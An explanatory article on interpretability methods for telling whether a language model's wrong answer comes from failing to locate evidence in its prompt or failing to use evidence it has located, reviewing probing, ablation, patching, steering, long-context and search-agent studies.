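# Separating failures to locate evidence from failures to use it in neural networks

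## The two kinds of failure and the ways of telling them apart

A neural network can answer a question wrongly even when its input contains the evidence for the right answer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, try to sort such errors into two kinds. In a *locating failure*, the relevant evidence never reaches the part of the network that forms the answer. In a *use failure*, the evidence reaches that part but does not determine the answer. Fixing a locating failure requires getting the evidence to the model in another way, whereas a use failure might be corrected inside the network without new information. Researchers who claim a use failure usually argue that the right answer was present inside the model even though it gave a wrong one. This "knows but misreports" diagnosis is hard to establish.

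A prompt might list eight people with a task each (Anna: paint, Boris: sweep, Clara: count, and five more), continue with irrelevant text, and end with "The task for Boris is:". The model might wrongly answer "paint", which is Anna's task. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports nearly the same test on 16 public language models. The test used nouns instead of people's names and put 64 random tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes) between the list and the question. Each trial used new pairs, so no model could have learned the answer in training.

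Two different failures could produce the same output, "paint". The model may have retrieved Anna's task instead of Boris's, so that "sweep" never reached the point where the model forms its answer. Or "sweep" may have reached that point, but something else outweighed it.

### From the prompt to the answer

Most current language models are transformers, which hold a vector for each token called its *hidden state*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the hidden state as a running sum. It starts as a vector that represents the token alone, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, which is why it is also called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, the *attention heads* and the *MLP*. Only the attention heads move information between tokens. The MLP transforms each token's hidden state separately. After the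 last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token (here the colon after "is") into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, the token with the highest score is the answer.

So "sweep", which stands near the top of the prompt, has to travel to the colon, and only attention heads can carry it. What a head adds to the hidden state of token *i* is

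$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token *j* and $A_{ij}$ is the *attention weight*, the share of its reading that the head gives to token *j*. The shares add up to one. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed after training, and they settle what the head takes from the tokens it reads and in what form it writes this down. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of tokens "completely separable" from the choice of what to move. The weights are also much the easier half to inspect, since anyone can plot them, whereas *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the moved content as the opaque half.

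For a single head, this division separates errors into two stages: the attention weights find "sweep", then everything downstream uses it. But a whole model has many heads in many layers, and the attention weights in a later layer depend on hidden states that earlier heads and MLPs have already written to. For example, an earlier head may have to mark "sweep" as belonging to Boris before any head at the colon can pick it out. If the marking goes wrong, the later head reads from the wrong place. This counts as a locating failure at the colon, even though it began as a failure to use information in an earlier layer.

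### Six methods on one prompt

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a fact from a hidden state. For the task list, they would run several hundred prompts with known answers, save the hidden state at the colon in some layer, and fit a weight vector for each possible task. They would then apply the probe to the prompt for which the model output "paint". If the probe returns "sweep", information about Boris's task was present at the colon in a form that a linear function can read, but this doesn't show whether the model's later layers read it.

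A correct probe on a wrong answer also does not show that the model lost the information on its way to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample. Let the right answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the hidden state equal *Z*, and let the model score the two options at 0 and *Z* − 2. The second score is then either −2 or −1, so the model always picks option 0. A probe on the hidden state is right on every error. But the second score also reveals *Z*, since it is −2 when *Z* is 0 and −1 when *Z* is 1. The information therefore reached the output, and the model erred because the offset of −2 kept the second score below the first.

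*Attention weights* can be inspected without any training. One checks whether the heads that read from the colon gave more weight to "sweep" or "paint". This shows where a head read, but a strong weight is poor evidence that the reading affected the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace could often construct quite different weights that gave effectively the same prediction. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), results of this kind moved the field from reading weights to intervening on heads.

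*Ablation* means switching off a component to see what the model can no longer do. Researchers overwrite the component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. If the model correctly answers "sweep" on some version of the prompt but fails to without a certain head, it needed that head for that version. In a common variant, researchers delete from the hidden state the one direction that a probe uses. If the model's accuracy barely changes, they conclude that it did not need the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that this deletion does not remove the information. A fresh probe, fitted after the deletion, recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. This can happen when a network stores the fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*). If the probe uses the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), which still contains the fact. Jiang instead removed directions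 until no linear probe could beat chance. In the two pretrained models, this lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03.

Ablation can also understate a component's role because other components compensate for its absence. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. The cause is still under discussion. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes at least some of this apparent self-repair to components whose effects already oppose each other in the intact model.

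*Activation patching* means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the answer changes. Suppose the model gets Boris's task right when the irrelevant text is removed. We save the hidden state at the colon from that run, at layer 20 for example. Then we run the failing prompt, replace the hidden state at the same position and layer with the saved one, and run the remaining layers. If the model now answers "sweep", the saved state was enough to restore the answer, and the later layers could use it.

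Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that copying activations in the opposite direction, from the bad run into the good one, tests something different, namely which activations the model needs to stay right. The two directions can give different results. Restoring one part of the network doesn't fix an answer that requires two parts together. When either part would be enough, spoiling one of them doesn't change the answer, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that one-at-a-time interventions therefore systematically miss such duplicated causes. A successful patch can also be misleading. Patching the whole hidden state at the colon in the last layer always succeeds, because by then the state contains the finished answer.

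*Steering* means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state while the model runs. In the version that Ravulapalli and colleagues used, the vector points from the average hidden state for the task the model named to the average for the task the probe decoded:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert\, u$$

Here *u* is the unit vector in that direction and α is 0.5, so the push is half as long as the hidden state. If the answer changes from "paint" to "sweep", the output is sensitive to that direction. This does not show that the model uses the same direction without the push.

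The *oracle evidence test* stays outside the network. The experimenter gives the model the correct evidence directly ("Boris: sweep. The task for Boris is:") and sees whether the error disappears. If it does, the model can use the evidence once it no longer has to search for it. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, builds a full protocol on this idea, with the same questions under four conditions: no evidence, the full text, passages that a search system retrieved, and the oracle evidence. The quantity of interest is the share of the possible gain that a condition *c* recovers,

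$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

where *S* is the score under each condition. Two models might both score 0.60 on the full text and 0.90 on oracle evidence. If the first scores 0.10 with no evidence, it recovers 0.625 of the gain. If the second scores 0.50 with no evidence, it recovers only 0.25, because most of its right answers did not need the text. Xia presents this as a measure of behaviour and makes no claim about the computation behind it.

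The oracle prompt is also usually shorter than the original, and length alone can affect accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce the evidence word for word in 970 of them, but its accuracy at solving the problems fell by 24.2%. An error that disappears with the oracle prompt may therefore have disappeared because the prompt was shorter. Padding the oracle prompt to the original length with neutral filler would rule out at least that explanation.

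In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied systems that store facts about a user over many conversations. They report that when those systems failed, the evidence was retrievable about ten times as often as it was missing. They judged this with a separate, simple search tool, which may have found facts that the failing system did not. Some of those errors may therefore be locating failures in the sense used here.

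### Four checks

Each of these methods has a limitation that another can partly address. The strength of a "knows but misreports" diagnosis depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Can a probe decode the right answer on the failed trials? High accuracy over all trials is not enough, since the probe may do well only where the model does well. The relevant number is *probe accuracy on failures*, how often the probe gives the right answer on trials where the model gave a wrong one. In the task list it has to beat 1 in 8, the rate of someone who guesses among the listed tasks. Ravulapalli and colleagues fitted the probe on a third of the trials, chose the layer on another third and reported results on the rest, because picking the best of several dozen layers on the reported trials would inflate the score.

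2. Does the decoding beat what simpler sources would give, and does it follow the question? A probe may exploit the wording of the input or the fact that some answers are more frequent than others, and with enough capacity it may simply memorise. Against memorising, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019): train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how well it does. Selectivity, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The best control depends on the shortcut one fears. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) the worry was that a probe could infer a hidden state's position in the text and predict that position's usual success rate, so one control shuffled the labels only among states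 at the same position. For the task list there is a more direct test. Keep the list exactly as it is and ask about each of the eight people in turn. A probe that detects only which tasks occur, or which came last, will be right once in eight times, whereas one that reads Boris's task should switch to Clara's when the question does.

3. Does moving the decoded state change the answer more than a random change of equal size? Any large push to a hidden state disturbs the output somehow. Without an intervention, on the other hand, even a very good probe says little about causes: *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took apart a probe for true and false statements and found that the internal features closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

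4. Does the intervention repair natural errors without spoiling right answers? Natural errors are those that the model makes by itself, as opposed to errors that an experimenter produced by corrupting the prompt. The *repair rate* is the share of wrong answers that an intervention corrects, and the *damage rate* is the share of right answers that it spoils.

A random direction is the minimum control for steering, and it can be too lenient. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering vectors for a target task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the target vector had a normalised effect of 0.824 and no comparison vector exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the target vector beat a random one by 0.544 to 0.175, but three structured vectors unrelated to the target reached between 0.612 and 0.665. The Qwen model responded to structured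 vectors more or less regardless of which one was used. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) matched controls both by length and by how much they disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts. The steering vectors had a mean effect of 0.124, while all the controls stayed near zero.

The repair rate alone is misleading when a model is mostly right. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, an intervention that repairs half of the errors and damages 6% of the right answers gains 5 right answers and loses between 5 and 6. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a net loss in practice when they steered an early training checkpoint of the model Pythia-1.4B toward the probe's answer. Overall accuracy on 400 trials fell from 0.255 to 0.238, although steering repaired 56 of 298 errors in one comparison at the same checkpoint.

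A further condition for diagnosing a use failure is that the decoded fact must be enough to determine the correct answer. In the task list, the decoded fact is the answer, but in many real problems it is only part of the information needed. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked 18 systems to choose an action in a described situation and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situation. For the six most accurate systems, between 73 and 85% of the wrong actions occurred in cases where the system answered every factual question correctly. Li and colleagues point out that this result indicates a large share of use failures only if the facts are sufficient, meaning that at least one action is correct in every situation compatible with those facts. If two situations share all the facts but require different actions, a system can answer every question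 correctly and still lack the information needed to choose the right action.

### Why a positive effect does not name the cause

Patching, steering and the oracle evidence test have the same logic: change one stage, leave the rest alone, and see whether errors become rarer. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, puts this into a definition. Boman describes a language model as a multi-tape Turing machine, a textbook model of a computer that keeps its data on several separate tapes. The raw input, the tokens, the internal activations, the scores and so on get a tape each, and an intervention $I_j$ changes one of them and lets the remaining pipeline run. The *stage sensitivity* is

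$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}[\text{error before}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{error after } I_j]$$

that is, the expected error rate without the intervention minus the expected error rate with it. A positive value means that the intervention reduces errors. Boman warns that it does not make stage *j* the unique root cause, because the stages interact and a change upstream alters everything downstream. The stage boundaries are themselves modelling choices. The paper offers the definition as a tool for future experiments and reports none of its own.

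Some invented figures make the warning concrete. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and experimenters can repair the locating stage, the use stage, or both. They count the wrong answers:

| | Use stage as it is | Use stage repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Locating stage as it is | 80 | 70 |
| Locating stage repaired | 60 | 10 |

Repairing both stages removes 70 of the 80 errors, but the number attributed to locating depends on which stage is repaired first. Repairing locating first lowers errors from 80 to 60, and repairing use then lowers them to 10, so locating accounts for 20 of the removed errors and use for 50. Repairing use first lowers errors from 80 to 70, and repairing locating then lowers them to 10, so use accounts for 10 and locating for 60. Locating's share is 29% in the first order and 86% in the second, for the same model and data.

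If no repair ever spoils a right answer, the arithmetic works out this way because twenty errors need only the locating repair, ten need only the use repair, and forty need both. Whichever repair comes second gets the credit for all forty. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021), a paper on how statisticians split a difference into parts, makes the same point with instant coffee, where the pleasure of a cup is credited to the water or the powder, depending on which you add last.

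The opposite interaction also occurs, where either repair alone would fix an error. Testing each repair separately then attributes that error to both stages, so the stages' shares can sum to more than 100%. Epidemiologists know this problem well, and *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of a disease attributed to several exposures may also exceed 100% in total.

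Averaging over all possible orders removes the dependence on any one of them. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends this average, the Shapley value from game theory, to forecasters who want to know which changed input moved their forecast. In the table above, it assigns 40 errors to locating and 30 to use. These add up to the total because the 40 joint errors are split evenly between the two, but each joint error still needs both repairs.

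## Answers missed in long prompts

In 2023, language models used a passage in a long prompt best when it was near the beginning or the end, and worst when it was in the middle. Liu, Lin and colleagues measured this in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt held 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. One passage contained the answer, and a search system had picked the others because they were related to the question. Liu and colleagues changed the position of the passage with the answer but not its text.

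The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on where the right passage appeared in the prompt. In the worst positions it scored below 56.1%, its accuracy with no passages at all. With only the right passage in the prompt, it scored 88.3%. So the model could usually answer from the passage, and something about the longer prompt made it less accurate.

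A second task used almost no natural language. The prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs of random 128-bit identifiers, and the model had to return the value for a given key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but several other models again did worst when the correct pair was in the middle of the list. Stating the key both before and after the list brought accuracy close to 100%. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden states of the pairs can depend on the requested key only if the key comes first. The key-value errors therefore look like failures to locate the pair, since adding the key before the list mostly removed them. The same change hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, so the cause of those errors remains unclear.

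### Position effects in 2026

*HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, found a different pattern from the earlier U-shape. Models generally favoured the most recent text in the prompt, and with long inputs they often did better when the evidence was in the middle than when it was at the start.

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the whole task instead of the evidence for it. They tested nine models from Chinese companies on grade-school maths problems, each placed at the end or in the middle of other text. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of other maths problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. When the filler was news and encyclopedia prose, it scored 2 percentage points higher in the middle than at the end.

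In the 64,000-token test, when the question was in the middle of the prompt, 98% of MiMo-v2-Flash's wrong answers matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems. Some matches are coincidences, because the answers are mostly small whole numbers. But across the five models tested first, 76% of errors matched a filler answer when the question was in the middle, against 22% when it was at the end. The models seem to have often solved the wrong problem or copied its solution. These tests are quite different from the 2023 experiment, where the question was always at the end and only the evidence moved.

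Newer releases did better. Three of the four stayed within 6 points of their end-position accuracy at 64,000 tokens, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 100% to 68%. But when the filler was unanswered problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length. Each figure is based on only 50 problems, so small differences may be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the problem at the end, MiMo-v2-Flash recovered to 96%. The model may just have read the second copy, so this does not show what happened to the first.

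### "Know but don't tell"

In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's hidden states encode the position of the evidence it needs. They ran Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on the two tasks from *Lost in the Middle*, with 100 key-value pairs or 30 passages per prompt. They placed the target at the start of the list and at each 10% step through it, which gave 11 positions, and made 10,000 prompts for each position. For every prompt, they saved the last token's hidden state at every layer. They trained one linear probe per layer to predict the target's position from these states, and tested the probes on prompts made from pairs or passages not used in training.

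On the key-value task, the probes improved layer by layer and were almost perfect by layer 13. Targets in the middle took more layers than those at the start or end. On the passages, the best probe also beat the model's own answers at every position, though the signal was weaker in that probe accuracy for targets in the middle fell after its peak. Lu and colleagues concluded that the models had identified where the information was but failed to use it, which they called "know but don't tell".

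The keys and values were random, so the model could tell which pair mattered only by matching the key in the question against the keys in the list. The key-value result shows that the model had done this matching by layer 13 and that the outcome was available at the last token. The further claim that the model failed to use this outcome is harder to defend.

The two scores in the comparison measure tasks of very different difficulty. The probe has to pick one of 11 positions, which is less than 3.5 bits of information and can be guessed correctly about 9% of the time, while the model has to write out a 128-bit value. Suppose the model always found the right pair but copied each of the 32 hexadecimal digits correctly only 99% of the time, with independent errors. It would get only about 72% of the values right ($0.99^{32} \approx 0.72$), and a perfect probe would beat it by 28 points because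 of copying errors alone.

In the key-value task, a hidden state can also encode the position of the right pair ("halfway down the list") without encoding its value, which is the evidence. A later attention head, of the kind covered in the next section, still has to copy the value from that position. If the copying fails, the value never reaches the last token, and the error is a locating failure by the definition used here, even if a probe recovers the position perfectly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that knowing a document's location is distinct from being able to cite from it.

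Another measurement in the same study fits this two-step picture. Lu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state of each intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. This gave them the probability of the right answer's first token at each layer. In prompts with 30 passages, the probability barely rose before layer 20, wherever the right passage stood. The position probes mostly peaked around layer 18, so the position became readable a little before the answer did. The answer may have been present earlier, though, because the logit lens can miss an answer that the model encodes in a different format from its output.

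Then there is the number that matters most for a "knows but misreports" diagnosis, probe accuracy on failures. Lu and colleagues do not report it. They state only that near-perfect decoding on the key-value task "holds true even when the LLM provides an incorrect answer". For that task, simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose the probe is right on a share *p* of all trials and the model is wrong on a share *e* of the same trials. Even if every mistake of the probe fell on one of the model's errors, the probe's accuracy on failures would be at least

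$$1 - \frac{1-p}{e}$$

If *p* were 0.99 and *e* were 0.20, the probe would have to be right on at least 95% of the failures. A near-perfect probe has to be good on the failures too, unless failures are very rare. For the passages, however, if *p* were 0.80 and *e* were 0.40, the probe might be right on as few as half of the failures, and you couldn't tell from the overall figures.

Choosing the best layer is another problem, though mostly not a statistical one. With 110,000 prompts, picking the highest of about 30 probe scores inflates the result very little. The problem is that a probe on the best layer is being compared with the model's final answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha explain why some gap in the probe's favour is to be expected anyway. The model computes its output scores from the final hidden state and picks its answer from those scores. Each step can lose information about the right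 answer but cannot add any, so an ideal decoder of the final hidden state can never do worse than the model's own answer. This argument does not cover layer 13, because later heads can still bring in new evidence. For the final layer, Ravulapalli and Chadha propose a fairer comparison that fits one decoder to the hidden state and another to the output scores, using the same trials, including the model's errors, and checking the result with a second prompt template.

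### Late layers and low accuracy

Lu and colleagues also found that the later the probe peaked, the less accurate the model's answers were (negative slope, p < 0.00005). They used prompts with 35 to 50 passages and included only positions at which the probe exceeded 60%. They took this to mean that a model that identifies the target earlier is more likely to answer correctly.

Each data point here is a position, such as the twentieth of 40 passages, not a single trial. Middle positions may have late peaks and poor answers for separate reasons. A better test would hold the position fixed, record the layer at which the probe becomes correct in each trial, and compare the trials the model got right with those it got wrong.

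The probe itself may cause part of the delay for middle positions. In two-dimensional plots of the middle layers, the hidden states for the 11 positions lay in order along a path. A probe that confuses neighbouring positions will do better at the two ends than in the middle, because each end has only one neighbour. Middle positions would need a clearer signal, and so perhaps more layers, to reach the same accuracy.

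None of this involved an intervention. A test on the key-value task could use two prompts with different lists, the first asking for pair 10 and the second for pair 50, and copy the last token's hidden state at layer 13 from the first run into the second. If the later layers use the encoded position, the model should return the value of pair 10 in the second list, which appears nowhere in the first prompt. If it returns the value of pair 10 from the first list, the state already contained the value. If it still returns the value of pair 50 from the second list, this state alone did not determine the answer.

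The last outcome would be hard to interpret. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) describes models that infer a task from a few examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, but patching a single position never transferred the task to another prompt. That required patching nearly all the positions at once. Adding noise at any one position disrupted nothing. The models used the information, but held so many copies of it that no single one mattered. Synthetic binding tasks, which a later section covers, make such interventions easier because the prompts are short and regular.

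### Two ways of checking a probe

The first way concerns the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

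A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the probe with a hidden layer could have learned nearly any task. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

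Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order, which matters for claims about where a model stores a fact. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probe could probably recognise words more easily from the first layer, and so memorise their tags.

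Researchers disagree about how to interpret control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but other tests of the same probes suggested the opposite. The objection is that using random labels does not guarantee that only the probe can have learned them, because a hidden state that identifies the word already contains most of what is needed to look up its random tag.

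Memorising is not a serious worry for Lu and colleagues' key-value probe, because the test prompts contained new keys. The passages allow a different shortcut. In the original data, people had marked the right paragraph and a search system had supplied the rest, so the right one may differ in style, and a probe could pick it out without using the question. Training the same probe on prompts with the question removed would show how well this shortcut works. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* used this kind of control when the suspected shortcut was position. All 50 probes in that study outperformed the control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

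The second way is to remove the decoded property and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a transformer trained to predict words from the text around them. As Jiang later did, they repeatedly trained a linear probe and deleted the directions it used, until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered hidden states.

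A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label. Removing this information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe could identify the coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) 92.3% of the time, and removing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

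Elazar and colleagues needed the random control because removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but it fell to 12.3% even when they deleted 738 random directions instead, so most of that drop is weak evidence about grammar. They also point out that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and that the boundaries might only be left over in the layer where they were deleted. Similarly, in Lu and colleagues' work, a later layer may still contain the position after the heads that use it have run.

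For the key-value task, the method would delete the position directions at layer 13 on prompts that the model answers correctly. If this lowered accuracy much more than deleting random directions did, it would show that the model needs the encoded position. It would not explain why the model fails on other prompts.

### Long prompts with the evidence in hand

Behavioural experiments avoid these difficulties because they don't examine hidden states. Du and colleagues tested whether a model that can repeat the evidence can also use it. They took short problems, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. The model had to solve the problem in one run and recite the evidence and question word for word in another. Any deviation in the recitation counted as a failure. The tasks were grade-school maths, multiple-choice questions, programming,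 and a simple exercise in adding three values from a list of 50 variables.

For Llama-3.1-8B, going from no filler to 30,000 tokens of it had these effects:

| Task | Correct answers | Exact recitations |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 96.0% → 11.0% | 100.0% → 83.0% |
| Grade-school maths | 87.8% → 75.5% | 99.1% → 89.0% |
| Multiple choice | 63.2% → 39.0% | 97.0% → 97.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 9.7% | 100.0% → 89.2% |

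Answer scores fell more than recitation scores on all four tasks, and much more on three of them. "Perfect retrieval" fairly describes only the multiple-choice results, but much of the drop came early. With 7,500 tokens of filler, scores had already fallen 59 points for answering the sums and 8 points for reciting them.

Du and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. When they replaced the essays with blank space, scores on the sums still fell 48 points at 30,000 tokens. When they blocked attention to the filler, so that only the distance between the evidence and the question differed from the short prompt, scores fell 50 points. With the blank space first and the evidence next to the question, as in the short prompt, scores fell 20 points. They conclude that length alone hurts performance. The last two results suggest at least two separate effects, one of distance and one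 of extra tokens that the model can attend to.

The larger commercial models did better. GPT-4o solved all the sums at every length when the filler was blank space. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

These results do not establish a failure to use evidence, although Du and colleagues present them as failures that occur despite successful retrieval. The recitation took place in a different run, and success there does not show that the model retrieved the values when answering. A model that recites can look back at the text for every word and can use the words it has just written to find its place. A model that answers "the sum is" may have to collect three values from 50 within a few tokens. In the blocked-attention test, the heads could not read filler, but they could still have read the wrong variable.

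The remedy Du and colleagues tried fits either explanation. They had the model recite the relevant text, then started a new, short prompt with only that text and the question. On the maths problems with 26,250 tokens of essays, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method resembles an oracle evidence test, except that the model retrieves the evidence itself. The result shows that the model could find the evidence when told to, and could use it in a short prompt.

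### Small models and search agents

Short prompts do not help every model this much. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models of 360 million to 7 billion parameters by giving them a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer to each question. With the passage, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 14.6% of the questions it had failed unaided, and the smaller models answered a lower share of theirs. The passage also caused the 7-billion-parameter model to miss 41.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

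Without help, the model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly. Supplying the passage corrected 14.6% of its wrong answers, a gain of about 11.9 percentage points, but made 41.6% of its right answers wrong, a loss of about 7.7 points. The net gain was about 4.2 points.

Pandey classified all 2,588 failures with automatic rules. Depending on the model, between 61% and 100% were "irrelevant generation", meaning text with no meaningful overlap with the passage. For the largest model, 24% of failures were refusals, where it replied that it could not tell from the context. In a rarer type of failure, a model asked who directed *Schindler's List* took the wrong name from the passage and answered "Liam Neeson".

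These results look far worse than the 76 to 89% that Liu and colleagues measured in 2023 with the right passage alone. Some of the difference arises because Pandey's models were smaller and mostly compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The scoring also differed. Liu and colleagues accepted any output that contained the right answer, while Pandey required an exact match, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as wrong. Accepting such answers raises 14.6% to about 21%. In addition, a passage that contains the answer string may not be enough to answer the question. Half of Pandey's questions came from a collection that requires combining several facts, and some passages may have mentioned the answer only in passing.

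Search agents add an earlier stage because they must bring the evidence into the prompt themselves. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on 830 difficult questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had marked which documents were sufficient to derive each answer. When an agent failed, Liu and Zhu recorded a retrieval gap if none of these documents had appeared in its search results, and a utilisation gap if at least one had.

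Missing evidence accounted for more errors than unused evidence in five of the six agents, at 51.6 to 64.1% of each agent's errors. The exception was Kimi K2.6, at 48.0%. These figures include runs that ended without an answer, often because the agent had run out of room in its prompt. Excluding those runs lowers the share to 24.4% for Kimi and from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch, so missing evidence remains the larger category in only four agents. The split also depends on the definition of "found", which requires only one sufficient document, even if the agent missed the others. In 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's unused-evidence errors (utilisation gaps), the agent had found only some of the marked documents.

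Finding the documents clearly matters. On 366 questions where some agents retrieved a sufficient document and others did not, the agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) found a related problem in agents that work with e-mail, calendars and databases. As the relevant information grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.5 completed fell from 96.0% to 14.7%. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls stopped increasing for most agents, although there was more to read. In the longest tasks, Claude's 200,000-token limit also pushed older material out of its prompt.

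But an agent can fail to find a document because it misused evidence it already had. All six of Liu and Zhu's agents had the same search system, so the differences in what they found came from their queries. On one question, GLM 5.1 misread a clue in the prompt, about bordering a region of a neighbouring country, as allowing an answer outside the United States. This led its search to Uttarakhand in India. It made the remaining clues fit and answered with the Himalayan monal. The correct answer was the mountain bluebird, Idaho's state bird.

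### Where each study draws the line

The shares of "found" and "unused" evidence in these studies cannot be compared directly, because each study counts evidence as found at a different point.

| Study | Evidence counts as found when |
|---|---|
| Liu and Zhu | at least one sufficient document has appeared in the search results |
| Pandey | a passage with the answer string is in the prompt |
| Du and colleagues | the model can recite the text in a separate run |
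| Lu and colleagues | a probe can read the target's position from the last token |

All four criteria can be met before the evidence reaches the part of the network that forms the answer. A document may appear in the search results and stay in the prompt for another 50,000 tokens without any attention head carrying the relevant sentence to the answer. Liu and Zhu would count this as a utilisation gap, but inside the model it is a locating failure. Pandey's irrelevant answers could likewise come from a failure to locate the passage, or from something else overriding it after the model located it. Utilisation gaps make up 52.0% of Kimi K2.6's errors, and anywhere from none to all of these gaps could be locating failures inside the network.

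## Attention heads that copy from the prompt

A few attention heads seem to carry much of the evidence from the prompt to the token where a language model forms its answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) called them *retrieval heads* in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* and identified them by how often they copy text from the prompt.

They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the experimenter hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. As the model writes its answer, a head earns credit for a token if that token occurs in the hidden sentence and the head gives its largest attention weight to the same token there. The *retrieval score* of a head *h* is

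$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the hidden text and $g_h$ is the set of tokens for which the head earned credit. Suppose the hidden text is "behind the green garden shed", each word is one token, and the model writes exactly these words:

| Token the model writes | Token with the head's largest weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| behind | "behind" in the hidden text | yes |
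| the | "the" in another sentence | no |
| green | "green" in the hidden text | yes |
| garden | "green" in the hidden text | no |
| shed | "shed" in the hidden text | yes |

The head earns credit for three of the five tokens, so its score is 0.6.

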